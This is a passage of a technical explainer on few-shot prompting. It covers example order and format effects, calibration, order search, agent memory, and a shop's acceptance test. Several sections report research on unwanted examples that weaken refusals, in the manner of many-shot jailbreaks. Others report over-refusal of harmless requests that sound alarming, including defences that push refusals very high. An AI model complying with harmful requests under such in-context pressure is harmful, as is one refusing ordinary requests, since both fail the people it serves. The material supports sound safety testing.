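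$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.70}} \approx 0.33$$

The table repeats this calculation for the other models.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Compliance with 32 ordinary examples, if it starts at 50% | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 33% | Dilution |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 35% | Dilution |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | 49% | Not significant |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | 53% | Slight amplification |

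Under the logarithmic formula, the first ordinary example has as much effect as going from 31 examples to 63. The formula for personas also has diminishing returns, but it follows a different curve.

The result for gpt-oss is small and doubtful. From its actual starting rate of 10.3%, 32 ordinary examples would raise compliance to only about 11.4%. The p-value is 0.011, but Dai and Patel calculated six such coefficients, counting those for two earlier versions of OLMo. The correction for multiple tests that they used in the previous experiment would require a p-value below 0.0083 here.

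OLMo's result is not significant (p = 0.11), but it rules out an effect like Gemma's. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for $\beta_2$ from about −0.026 to +0.003, so going from 0 to 32 ordinary examples would change a 50% rate to between 48% and 50%.

Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary examples steer Llama and Gemma back toward their usual persona, even though most of these examples have nothing to do with safety. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and any harmless text of the same length might also weaken the influence of the unwanted examples. Replacing the ordinary examples with a few pages of an encyclopedia would help separate the two explanations.

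The coefficients also come from prompts that all contained at least eight unwanted examples, so they don't directly apply to the library's prompt, where every example is harmless. Dai and Patel leave open whether developers could use ordinary examples as a defence.

### One model at three stages of training

OLMo's published versions come from successive stages of training, so they show when ordinary examples stopped affecting refusals. The first version was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The second was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The finished model was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

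| Version of OLMo | $\beta_2$ | Compliance with 32 ordinary examples, if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 58% |
| After DPO | −0.011 | 49% |
| Finished model | −0.012 | 49% |

In the first version of the model, harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests. After DPO, this effect was no longer detectable. Judging by the p-values, the two coefficients are about ten standard errors apart, so chance can't explain the change. It looks as if general helpfulness and willingness to answer harmful requests were partly the same thing in the earlier version and separate in the later one.

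Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the new training data introduced at the same stage. If those data contained many pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal, further supervised fine-tuning on the same refusals might have had the same effect. A fair test would train one copy of an early version with DPO and another with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, then compare the coefficients. The result would still apply to only one model family, and most developers don't release the intermediate versions needed to repeat the test on others. Whatever made the finished OLMo model insensitive to ordinary examples also didn't have that effect on Llama and Gemma.

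### The order of mixed examples

Dai and Patel also kept equal numbers of ordinary and unwanted examples and changed only their order. Compliance rates differed between arrangements by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In gpt-oss they differed by 1 or 2 points, roughly what chance would produce among five arrangements with 2,808 replies each.

All three sensitive models showed recency bias, a more consistent pattern than Lu and colleagues found for sentiment labels. The difference may arise because the two kinds of example here demonstrate opposite behaviours, while positive and negative reviews both illustrate the same task.

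Like the persona formula, the logistic model does not account for the order of the examples. But reordering them changed Gemma's compliance by about twice as much as the model's coefficient predicts for adding 32 ordinary examples at 50% compliance. A safety test that uses only one order could therefore be badly misleading, particularly for an application where outsiders can supply examples.

### Copying the format of a refusal

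A model can follow the format of the examples without following their behaviour. To measure this, Dai and Patel began every example answer with "Answer:" and checked whether the model's replies to harmful requests began the same way. Llama copied the opening in 86.9% of its refusals. For example, a refusal to write the limerick about the colleague's umbrella might read "Answer: I'm sorry, but I can't write about private individuals."

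Llama used this opening in at least 86% of its replies, whatever the mix of examples. But in a matching test without the opening, where a quarter of the examples were unwanted, it complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples.

Gemma rarely copied "Answer:", but it did copy a second opening, which suited helpful replies better than refusals. This opening appeared in 52.1% of Gemma's compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals. Llama used the same opening in 51.5% of its refusals, even when the result sounded odd. OLMo resembled Llama but copied less often. When gpt-oss refused, it almost never used either opening, because it gave a standard refusal instead.

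Dai and Patel conclude that refusal overrides the format of the examples in Gemma, while format and refusal are determined separately in Llama. This is plausible, but they tested only the first few words of each reply. A model that begins every refusal with the same stock phrase can't also copy the examples' opening, yet it might still copy a list or a closing line. Ending each example with a fixed phrase would show whether Gemma drops the whole format or only the opening.

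Automated tests can mistake a refusal for an answer. When Llama apologizes after the label "Answer:", software that extracts whatever follows the label will record the apology as an answer, and a program that looks for "I'm sorry" at the start of the reply will miss it. A new template could then appear to change the refusal rate when it has only changed where the apology appears.

### When a reply is not a refusal

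Dai and Patel's compliance rates include replies in which the model asks what the user means, offers general safety advice or gives a useless answer. So Llama's 33.8% rate without examples doesn't mean that the model gave harmful help with a third of the requests.

Clarifying questions can be common. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorted replies from 13 models into six categories, including refusals, requests for clarification and safe partial help. The models received different safety instructions and a mix of harmful, harmless and conflicting requests. Between 14% and 18% of the replies were refusals, while about a third asked for clarification. A measure that recorded only refusal or compliance would count all those questions as compliance.

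The exact shares are uncertain because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests. When a person checked 105 replies from the three strongest models, the person and the classifier agreed on only 68.6%, and most of the disagreements concerned safe partial help. But even with accurate labels, a binary compliance rate can change when safety doesn't. If ordinary examples led Gemma to say "I can't help with that" where it had previously asked a question, its compliance rate would fall without making any reply safer. To measure harm, people or a tested judge have to assess the content of the replies that aren't refusals.

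### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A developer who adds refusal examples to make a chatbot safer could cause more of these mistakes.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to distinguish a model that has become better at recognising unsafe requests from one that simply refuses more. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

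$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means it refuses both kinds more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to compare vague safety instructions with explicit ones that also covered what to do when in doubt. The explicit instructions lowered $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363 but didn't significantly change $d'$, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of harmless ones under the vague instructions, and 80% and 5.8% under the explicit ones. If it received 2,000 risky-looking requests, 20 of them actually unsafe, it would refuse one more unsafe request and about 25 more harmless ones under the explicit instructions than under the vague ones.

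That study varied instructions, not examples, and its three strongest models saw no more than 30 requests each in this part. More direct evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, who compared 11 defences on six small open models. One of them, in-context defence, adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt. The requests came from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless requests that sound unsafe and 200 that really are unsafe. (The paper gives these numbers the other way round, but its percentages fit this version.)

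| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, without defence | Unsafe requests accepted, with examples | Harmless requests fully refused, without defence | Harmless requests fully refused, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 35.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
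| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |

In the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, acceptance of unsafe requests fell from 7.5% to 6.5%. The examples reduced acceptance in three models and increased it in the other three. The changes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen amount to three requests or fewer, so they could easily be noise. Refusals of harmless requests rose in four of the five models in the table. In Llama, refusals of everyday requests from another dataset rose from 1.6% to 4.3%.

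With the examples, DeepSeek refused more unsafe requests but was no better at telling them from harmless ones. Its $d'$ went from about 2.40 to 2.32, while $c$ fell from 0.29 to 0.03, which looks like a shift in willingness to refuse. Mistral did worse on both kinds of request.

When someone asked why black beans should never be president, for example, a model with in-context defence wrongly refused, saying it couldn't help with racial discrimination. In-context defence caused fewer of these mistaken refusals than some other defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, reduced Mistral's acceptance of unsafe requests to 1%, but the model then refused 80.8% of the harmless ones. In another test, in-context defence lowered Llama's accuracy on health questions from 53% to 36% but barely changed the scores of Mistral and Qwen.

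### Combining examples with safety instructions

Developers often put examples alongside a written safety instruction. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two work well together. One instruction described the model's role as a safe assistant, and another described its task as giving safe answers. The researchers added either three ordinary examples or three examples of refusals, then measured the share of safe replies to harmful requests disguised in various ways.

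They conclude that examples help role instructions and harm task instructions, but the first half of this conclusion depends on which models they count. Their averages for the role instruction leave out a reasoning model that did much worse with examples, while those for the task instruction include it. Averaging over the same five models each time gives a different picture:

| Change in safe replies (points) | Three ordinary examples | Three refusal examples |
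|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Task instruction | −6.6 | −8.7 |

The average change over several benchmarks is also negative in all four cases, from −0.6 to −4.0 points, with large differences between models. Under the task instruction, adding three ordinary examples reduced one older model's rate of safe replies from 96.5% to 75.3%. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, so the difference between role and task instructions could be due to the particular wording. But the results show that adding examples of refusals to a safety instruction can make a model less safe.

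Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, report better results when the developer adds a single fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. They say this restores refusals that a long series of unwanted examples has weakened. They argue that each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning, and that the refusal pulls the model's internal vectors back. Because of the causal mask, though, an example placed after the request can affect those vectors only at later tokens, including the one from which the model starts its answer.

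Ordinary benchmarks can fail to show that such defences make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add safety text, rather than examples, to the prompt of a different type of language model. Both kept average refusals below 1% on science, maths and programming questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 points. A developer who adds refusal examples to the library's chatbot should therefore test it with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as where to find the murder mysteries or which book explains how to poison rats.

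## Keeping a few-shot prompt steady

A developer can test a prompt carefully and still get different answers a month later because the examples have changed. People who didn't write the prompt can often edit its examples.

| Source of the examples | Who can change them | How an accident can happen |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt file | The developers | Someone sorts or reformats the examples while tidying the file |
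| A shared template library | Everyone who maintains the library | An update changes the separators in every prompt that uses it |
| Automatic retrieval | Anyone who can add to the collection | A new entry displaces an old one or changes the order |
| The user's message | The user | A customer pastes in an old exchange, and the model imitates it |
| An agent's memory | The agent, through its own past work | The agent stores a mistake and copies it later |

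Automatic retrieval searches a collection for the examples most similar to each query, so two customers may get quite different prompts. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Some agents store their finished work and retrieve it as examples for later tasks.

### When an agent learns from its own work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, running mostly on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved one to four of them for each new task.

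The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Changing what the agents were allowed to store provides better evidence.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
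|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The third agent's differences were less than 1 point and could be chance. The researchers also gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks with the correct paths in place of its own. It did better with the correct paths, and under the two laxer storage rules the gap grew over time. This fits the explanation that the agent copied its mistakes, stored the copies and then copied those.

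The strictest rule worked best, but it requires the right answers, which an agent in real use doesn't have. The researchers used it to simulate a human reviewer. Approval by a language model helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent performed worse with it than when storing nothing.

Deleting records had similarly mixed results. When the researchers judged the work against known answers and removed examples that had repeatedly led to poor results, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the work instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge discarded good examples. Removing rarely retrieved records was safer. It cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy, leaving fewer entries for a person to check.

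*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that even corrected records of past work can cause errors when the new situation differs slightly. It also describes systems that store general lessons instead of whole episodes.

### Controlling the examples

Someone with access to any of these sources could also add, remove, relabel or rearrange examples on purpose, so it makes sense to control every change.

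A record of origin lists each example's author, source and approver. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the developer can remove everything that came from it. For an agent's memory, the record should also list the earlier examples the agent used, so that a developer who finds a mistake can trace the later work it may have influenced.

Reviewing changes also helps keep a prompt steady. OpenAI advises developers to keep prompts in their application's code, so that changes go through code review, tests and the normal release process. It has scheduled its own service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A reviewer can overlook a moved example or a missing line break, but an automatic test can catch these by comparing the finished prompt, character by character, with the approved version. The test has to check the text that the software sends, because a library update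 can change the separators without changing the prompt file.

Fixing the order is easy when the examples are always the same. A retrieval system can sort the examples it finds by a stable property, such as an ID number, so that a tiny change in a similarity score doesn't rearrange them. This makes the order repeatable, though not necessarily good, and the examples can still change from one query to the next.

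Finally, developers can separate trusted examples from outside text by putting reviewed examples in the developer message and customers' emails and web pages elsewhere, between clearly named tags. OpenAI recommends such tags to show where a document begins and ends. The model can still imitate a pattern in the text between them, though. Developers should therefore test an application that passes on customers' emails with some emails that contain old questions and answers.

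### Deciding whether to use examples

The order of examples can't affect a prompt that has none. OpenAI advises developers to start without examples, add a few if the results are poor, and fine-tune a model only if that fails too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company also recommended starting without examples for its o-series reasoning models.

For a prompt that already has examples, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeating the same tests. It advises keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. In some of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens. OpenAI treats these figures as a rough indication, and they don't show how much the examples mattered because the advice also covers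 instructions and tools.

Anthropic is more favourable to examples, at least for tone and format, but its advice differs less than it seems to because examples help with some tasks more than others. Worked solutions add little when a strong model already solves maths problems step by step. Examples of a shop's preferred layout or tone are more useful because the model can't predict those preferences.

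Even for tone, a precise instruction may be enough without examples. OpenAI considers labels such as "friendly" ambiguous and suggests describing the writing itself, for instance by telling the model to acknowledge a customer's specific problem before giving the next step. The wording of an instruction can also affect the answers, so the developer should test the prompt both with examples and with only the instruction.

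### Correcting a bias towards one label

If a classification prompt needs examples, the developer can keep them unchanged and correct the probabilities the model gives to the labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traces much of GPT-3's instability to three biases and presents a method for making this correction.

Majority label bias is a preference for the label that most of the examples have. Recency bias, a preference for answers that appear near the end of the prompt, can outweigh it. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were. In a test of factual recall with four examples, the model repeated the answers from all four too often, by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first two and by 14.3 and 16.1 for the last two. Common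 token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases usually shift the probabilities in a similar way for every query. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive such high probabilities that the usual 50% cut-off led to many mistakes. Moving the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, because the model still generally gave Positive a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones.

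Finding a better cut-off normally takes labelled reviews. Contextual calibration avoids this by putting a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the review would go. An unbiased model would consider both labels equally likely, so any difference is an estimate of the bias. If $c_y$ is the probability of label $y$ for the content-free input and $p_y$ is its probability for a real query, the corrected probability is

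$$q_y = \frac{p_y / c_y}{\sum_k p_k / c_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels. (The paper describes the last step slightly differently, but the chosen label is the same.)

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for Positive and 0.3 for Negative, and gives the lamp review 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lamp review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
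| Lamp review divided by content-free input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| After dividing by the total, 2.190 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the label from Positive to Negative. The lamp review was labelled Positive only because the prompt biased the model toward that label, and the model gave Positive a lower probability for the review than for "N/A". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 70%.

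The correction often helped a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tried five random sets of examples for each task, and the table shows some of their results with four examples per prompt.

| Task and size of GPT-3 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2.7 billion | 59.1% | 79.9% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Film reviews, 175 billion | 93.6% | 94.3% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
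| News topics, 175 billion | 61.0% | 85.9% | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Types of question, 2.7 billion | 25.8% | 38.6% | 11.5 | 13.2 |

The standard deviations measure variation across sets of examples in arbitrary order, so they don't isolate the effect of order. The last row shows that calibration can raise accuracy without making it steadier.

How much calibration improves accuracy depends on the content-free input. In a test on film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

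The correction in *Calibrate Before Use* works less well when the model has to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match perfectly, so the model may have a good reason to prefer one label, and the correction treats that preference as bias. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from real queries. It averages each label's log probability over a batch and subtracts that average from the label's log probability for each query.

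That works if the labels are about equally common in the batch. Suppose instead that 90% of the shop's reviews are positive, and that an unbiased model always gives the right label a probability of 0.9. The average still favours Positive, because most of the reviews are positive. The calculation then raises the cut-off for Positive to about 85%, so a new review with a correctly estimated 80% chance of being positive is labelled Negative.

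Both methods need the labels' probabilities, which some current models don't provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 doesn't support the setting that returns them. The methods also need a fixed list of labels, so neither can correct the tone of a letter.

### Searching for a good order

A developer can search for a good example order without access to the model's probabilities, by scoring each order on anything measurable, including tone. Li and colleagues found that trying a few dozen random orders was often enough for classification. A more systematic search uses the results of earlier attempts to decide which orders to try next.

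Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use the Plackett–Luce distribution for this. Each example $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and examples with higher scores tend to come earlier. The order fills up from the front, and the chance that an example comes next is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The probability of a whole order $\pi$ of $n$ examples is therefore

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j \in R_r} e^{\theta_j}}$$

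where $\pi_r$ is the example in place $r$ and $R_r$ is the set of examples still available for that place.

In the sentiment prompt, let $e^{\theta}$ be 4 for the soup review, 2 for the zip, 1 for the guide and 1 for the room. The soup review comes first with probability 4/8. If it does, the zip comes second with probability 2/4, and then the guide comes third with probability 1/2. This order has probability 1/8, three times what it would be if every order were equally likely.

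The search has seven steps:

1. Give every example the same score, which makes all orders equally likely.
2. Draw 15 orders. The program adds random noise of a particular kind to each score and sorts the examples by the result, which gives exactly the probabilities in the formula.
3. Test the model with each order on labelled questions.
4. Keep the best three orders.
5. Raise the scores of examples that tend to come early in those three, and lower the others.
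6. Go back to step 2 until there have been 15 rounds.
7. Draw ten orders from the final distribution, test them on separate labelled questions and keep the best.

The simplest version of step 5 uses each example's average place in the three best orders, counting from 0. With the settings in the paper, the new score is 0.3 times the old score minus 0.7 times this average. Suppose the soup review came first in two of the orders and second in the other, while the room review came last in two and third in the other. Their averages are 0.33 and 2.67, so after one round the soup review's score is 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63 higher. When both are still available, the soup review is about five times as likely to be placed next, since $e^{1.63}$ is about 5.1.

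One set of scores can't represent a rule such as "put the zip second, but only if the soup comes first". Another version of the method combines four sets of scores and can represent some of these rules. The table shows its average accuracy on five classification tasks.

| Model and number of examples | Original order | Best of the random orders | Plackett–Luce search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 examples | 71.2% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
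| Qwen2.5 7B, 8 examples | 72.6% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16 examples | 73.4% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 32 examples | 74.3% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 examples | 70.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8 examples | 73.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 examples | 73.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | 76.3% | 78.0% | 79.9% |

The random search tried as many orders as the Plackett–Luce search and scored 1.3 to 3.5 points higher than the original order. The Plackett–Luce search added another 0.2 to 1.9 points. It is of little use with four examples, because a developer can test all 24 possible orders.

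The method also works on maths problems, whose answers have no fixed set of labels. With 32 examples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1% on GSM8K with the original order, 40.4% with the best random order and 42.8% with the Plackett–Luce search. These scores are low for this model, which did much better in the tests by Li and colleagues. The prompts may have made the model less likely to write out its steps, and changing that could raise scores more than any reordering of the examples.

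The search needs plenty of labelled data and computing. Batorski and Swoboda used 1,000 labelled questions, 800 for the rounds and 200 for the final choice. If the model has to answer all 800 questions with each of the 225 orders in the rounds, that makes 180,000 answers for one prompt. They ran the search separately for each task and tested only these two models. A developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new model, since a good order for one may not suit another.

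### Averaging over arrangements

An application can ask the model the same question with the examples in several orders, or with several templates, and take the most common answer. This needs no labelled data, but running five arrangements takes about five times as much compute as running one. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as labels or numbers, so it doesn't work for text like letters, where each answer is worded differently.

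*Batch-ICL* (2024) proposes averaging the effects of the examples inside the model. It treats each example as if it caused a small training step, although the weights don't change. The method processes each example separately, so earlier ones can't affect later ones. It then averages their effects, which makes their order irrelevant, and applies the result to a prompt without examples.

In the paper's tests, the method did better than the average order on various tasks. It could still do worse than the best order, and it loses any benefit the model gets from comparing examples with one another. A variant with several passes lets the examples interact more. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, which rules out most commercial models.

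### Training against the worst order

Developers with their own model could train it to ignore the order of examples. The obvious way, training on many random orders, improves the average result but can leave some orders with poor results. Suppose one version of a model scores 92%, 90% and 64% with three orders, and another scores 80%, 79% and 78%. The first has the better average, 82% against 79%, but the second is much steadier.

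*PEARL* (2025), which aims to make models "permutation-resilient", draws on distributionally robust training. This kind of training concentrates on the cases a model handles worst. For the order of examples, the goal is

$$\min_w \max_\pi L(w, \pi)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi$ for an order and $L$ for the error with that order. The inner part finds the order with the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. By this standard, the second model is better because its lowest score is 78%.

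Training a model for the worst-case order of examples suits applications where outsiders can influence that order. The training adds expense and may slightly lower average performance. It also doesn't protect the model from false labels or a change of separator.

### Several remedies on the same tasks

Researchers often choose their own tasks and models to test a remedy, which makes results hard to compare. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies for sensitivity to templates under the same conditions. They used 33 classification and 19 multiple-choice tasks from Natural Instructions, a public collection, with 1,000 questions per task. They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

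The researchers tested ten templates per task, which differed in capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of the options. Every prompt for a task contained the same two examples in the same order. For each remedy, the researchers compared the gap between the best and worst templates with the gap under an ordinary few-shot prompt.

| Remedy | How it works | Effect on the spread | Effect on accuracy |
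|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects the average preference for each label | Smaller in 6 of 8 models | Higher in all 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the label probabilities over several templates | Smaller in 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA on varied templates | Fine-tunes the model on prompts in many formats | Smaller in 1, larger in 1, unclear in 6 | Much higher |

A fourth remedy, sensitivity-aware decoding, replaces random tokens in the input and penalises answers that change. It had the lowest average rank for accuracy of all the methods, including the ordinary prompt. The researchers also rewarded a model during training for giving the same answer under two templates, but this led to a larger spread and lower accuracy than LoRA without the reward.

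Template ensembles performed poorly because one bad template can outweigh several good ones. Suppose three templates give Positive a probability of 0.4 and a fourth gives it 0.95. The average is 0.54, so the ensemble answers Positive, although Negative is more likely under three of the four templates and would win a majority vote.

LoRA improved accuracy because it learned from labelled answers, which the other remedies didn't use. Training on varied templates did little to make the models steadier. This is some evidence for training on the worst cases instead of random ones, but Seleznyov and colleagues didn't test that.

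#### When the data change

The results changed when the test data no longer matched a remedy's assumptions. In one test, the researchers removed questions until 90% of those left had the same answer. They switched to the Matthews correlation, which doesn't reward a model for always choosing the most common label, and ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5.

| Method | Average rank, original data | Average rank, 90% with one label |
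|---|---|---|
| LoRA on varied templates | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary few-shot prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Every method did worse on the unbalanced data, but batch calibration declined the most and did worse than the ordinary prompt. The shop's reviews pose the same problem because they are mostly positive. A developer who knows roughly how common each label is could account for that in the correction, but would have to keep the estimate up to date.

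LoRA still ranked first there, but it depended on training data from the same tasks. When the researchers trained the models on an outside dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt. New combinations of familiar template parts made little difference to LoRA, perhaps because it hadn't made the models much steadier to begin with.

#### Written answers and larger models

The models' scores also varied more across templates when the models wrote their answers than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across templates was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 5.5 and 3 points respectively. Seleznyov and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities where possible. However, a written answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly after some tidying,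 so some of the instability may come from the scoring, as in the experiments by Hua and colleagues.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On some tasks the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Chance could explain a good part of the larger models' averages. If the scores on 10% of the questions differed at random between any two templates, ten templates tested on 1,000 questions would normally show a spread of about 2.2 points.

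A majority vote over templates reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so voting seems worth the extra computation when steady answers matter more than a higher score. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments didn't cover free text or multi-step reasoning.

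### An acceptance check for support replies

A shop that wants a model to draft replies to customers' emails can still check whether its prompt is steady enough to use, although none of the label corrections or votes would help. Suppose the prompt has an instruction and four example replies, and the shop has 600 old emails about deliveries and returns that it didn't use when writing the prompt. Sixty of them sound alarming but are harmless, such as "This kettle is killing me, how do I get rid of it?"

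The developer prepares seven runs. Two use the current prompt, to measure the noise. Three reorder the examples so that, across these orders and the current one, each example comes first once and last once. One puts a row of dashes between the examples, and one has no examples. All seven use the same emails, model version and settings.

Reviewers who don't know which prompt produced a reply check whether it states the right policy and next step. They also rate the tone of 100 replies from each run. A reply passes if it answers the question directly, mentions the customer's specific problem and contains no empty praise. The developer separately counts how many of the 60 alarming emails the model refuses to answer.

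The shop sets its thresholds before seeing any results. At least 93% of the current prompt's replies must be correct, at least 85 of the 100 rated replies must have a good tone, and the model may refuse no more than one of the 60 emails. For each variation, the shop wants to rule out a loss of 3 points or more in correct replies. If $g$ replies go from wrong to right, $l$ go from right to wrong and $N$ is the number of emails, then

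$$d = \frac{g - l}{N}, \qquad \text{lower limit} = d - 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{(g + l)/N - d^2}{N}}$$

The variation passes if the lower limit is above −3 points. Here are some invented results.

| Run | Correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Difference (points) | Lower limit (points) | Good tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 95.0% | | | | | 91 |
| Current prompt again | 95.0% | 9 | 9 | 0.0 | −1.4 | 90 |
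| Second order | 94.7% | 12 | 14 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 90 |
| Third order | 91.3% | 8 | 30 | −3.7 | −5.7 | 83 |
| Fourth order | 94.8% | 10 | 11 | −0.2 | −1.7 | 92 |
| Dashes | 95.2% | 13 | 12 | +0.2 | −1.5 | 91 |
| No examples | 94.0% | 10 | 16 | −1.0 | −2.7 | 66 |

Suppose also that the model refuses one alarming email in each run. The current prompt meets all its thresholds, but the third order fails. Whether the shop can use the prompt depends on what sets the order of the examples. If the examples are in a reviewed file and an automatic test compares every finished prompt with the approved one, the third order shouldn't reach a customer. If a retrieval system arranges the examples, it could, so the developer has to lock the order or change the examples before using the prompt.

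Without the examples, the model's output passes for correctness but not for tone. The examples therefore help with tone, and the developer could try replacing them with a precise description of it. Any revised prompt needs testing on new emails, because the developer has now seen which of the old ones went wrong.

With 600 emails, a variation that is as good as the current prompt would still fail these thresholds about 6% of the time, so it's worth rerunning the test after a narrow failure. The test for refusals is weaker, because even if the model refused none of the 60 emails, its true refusal rate for such emails could be almost 5%.

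The shop should repeat the check whenever the examples, the template library or the retrieval software changes, and especially when the model changes. OpenAI recommends that applications use a fixed model version and that developers rerun their tests before switching to another. The old model's replies to the same emails can be the baseline.

Switching models can even move the examples. OpenAI's API has an "instructions" field, which the company describes as a place for rules, goals and examples of good replies. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI puts the contents of this field after the input instead of before it. If the shop keeps its examples there and sends each email as the input, upgrading moves the examples after the customer's email, even though nobody has edited the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou found that many smaller models performed worse with examples in this position. The position may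 not affect GPT-6.2, but the shop can find out by running the check once with the examples in that field and once with them in a developer message at the start of the input.
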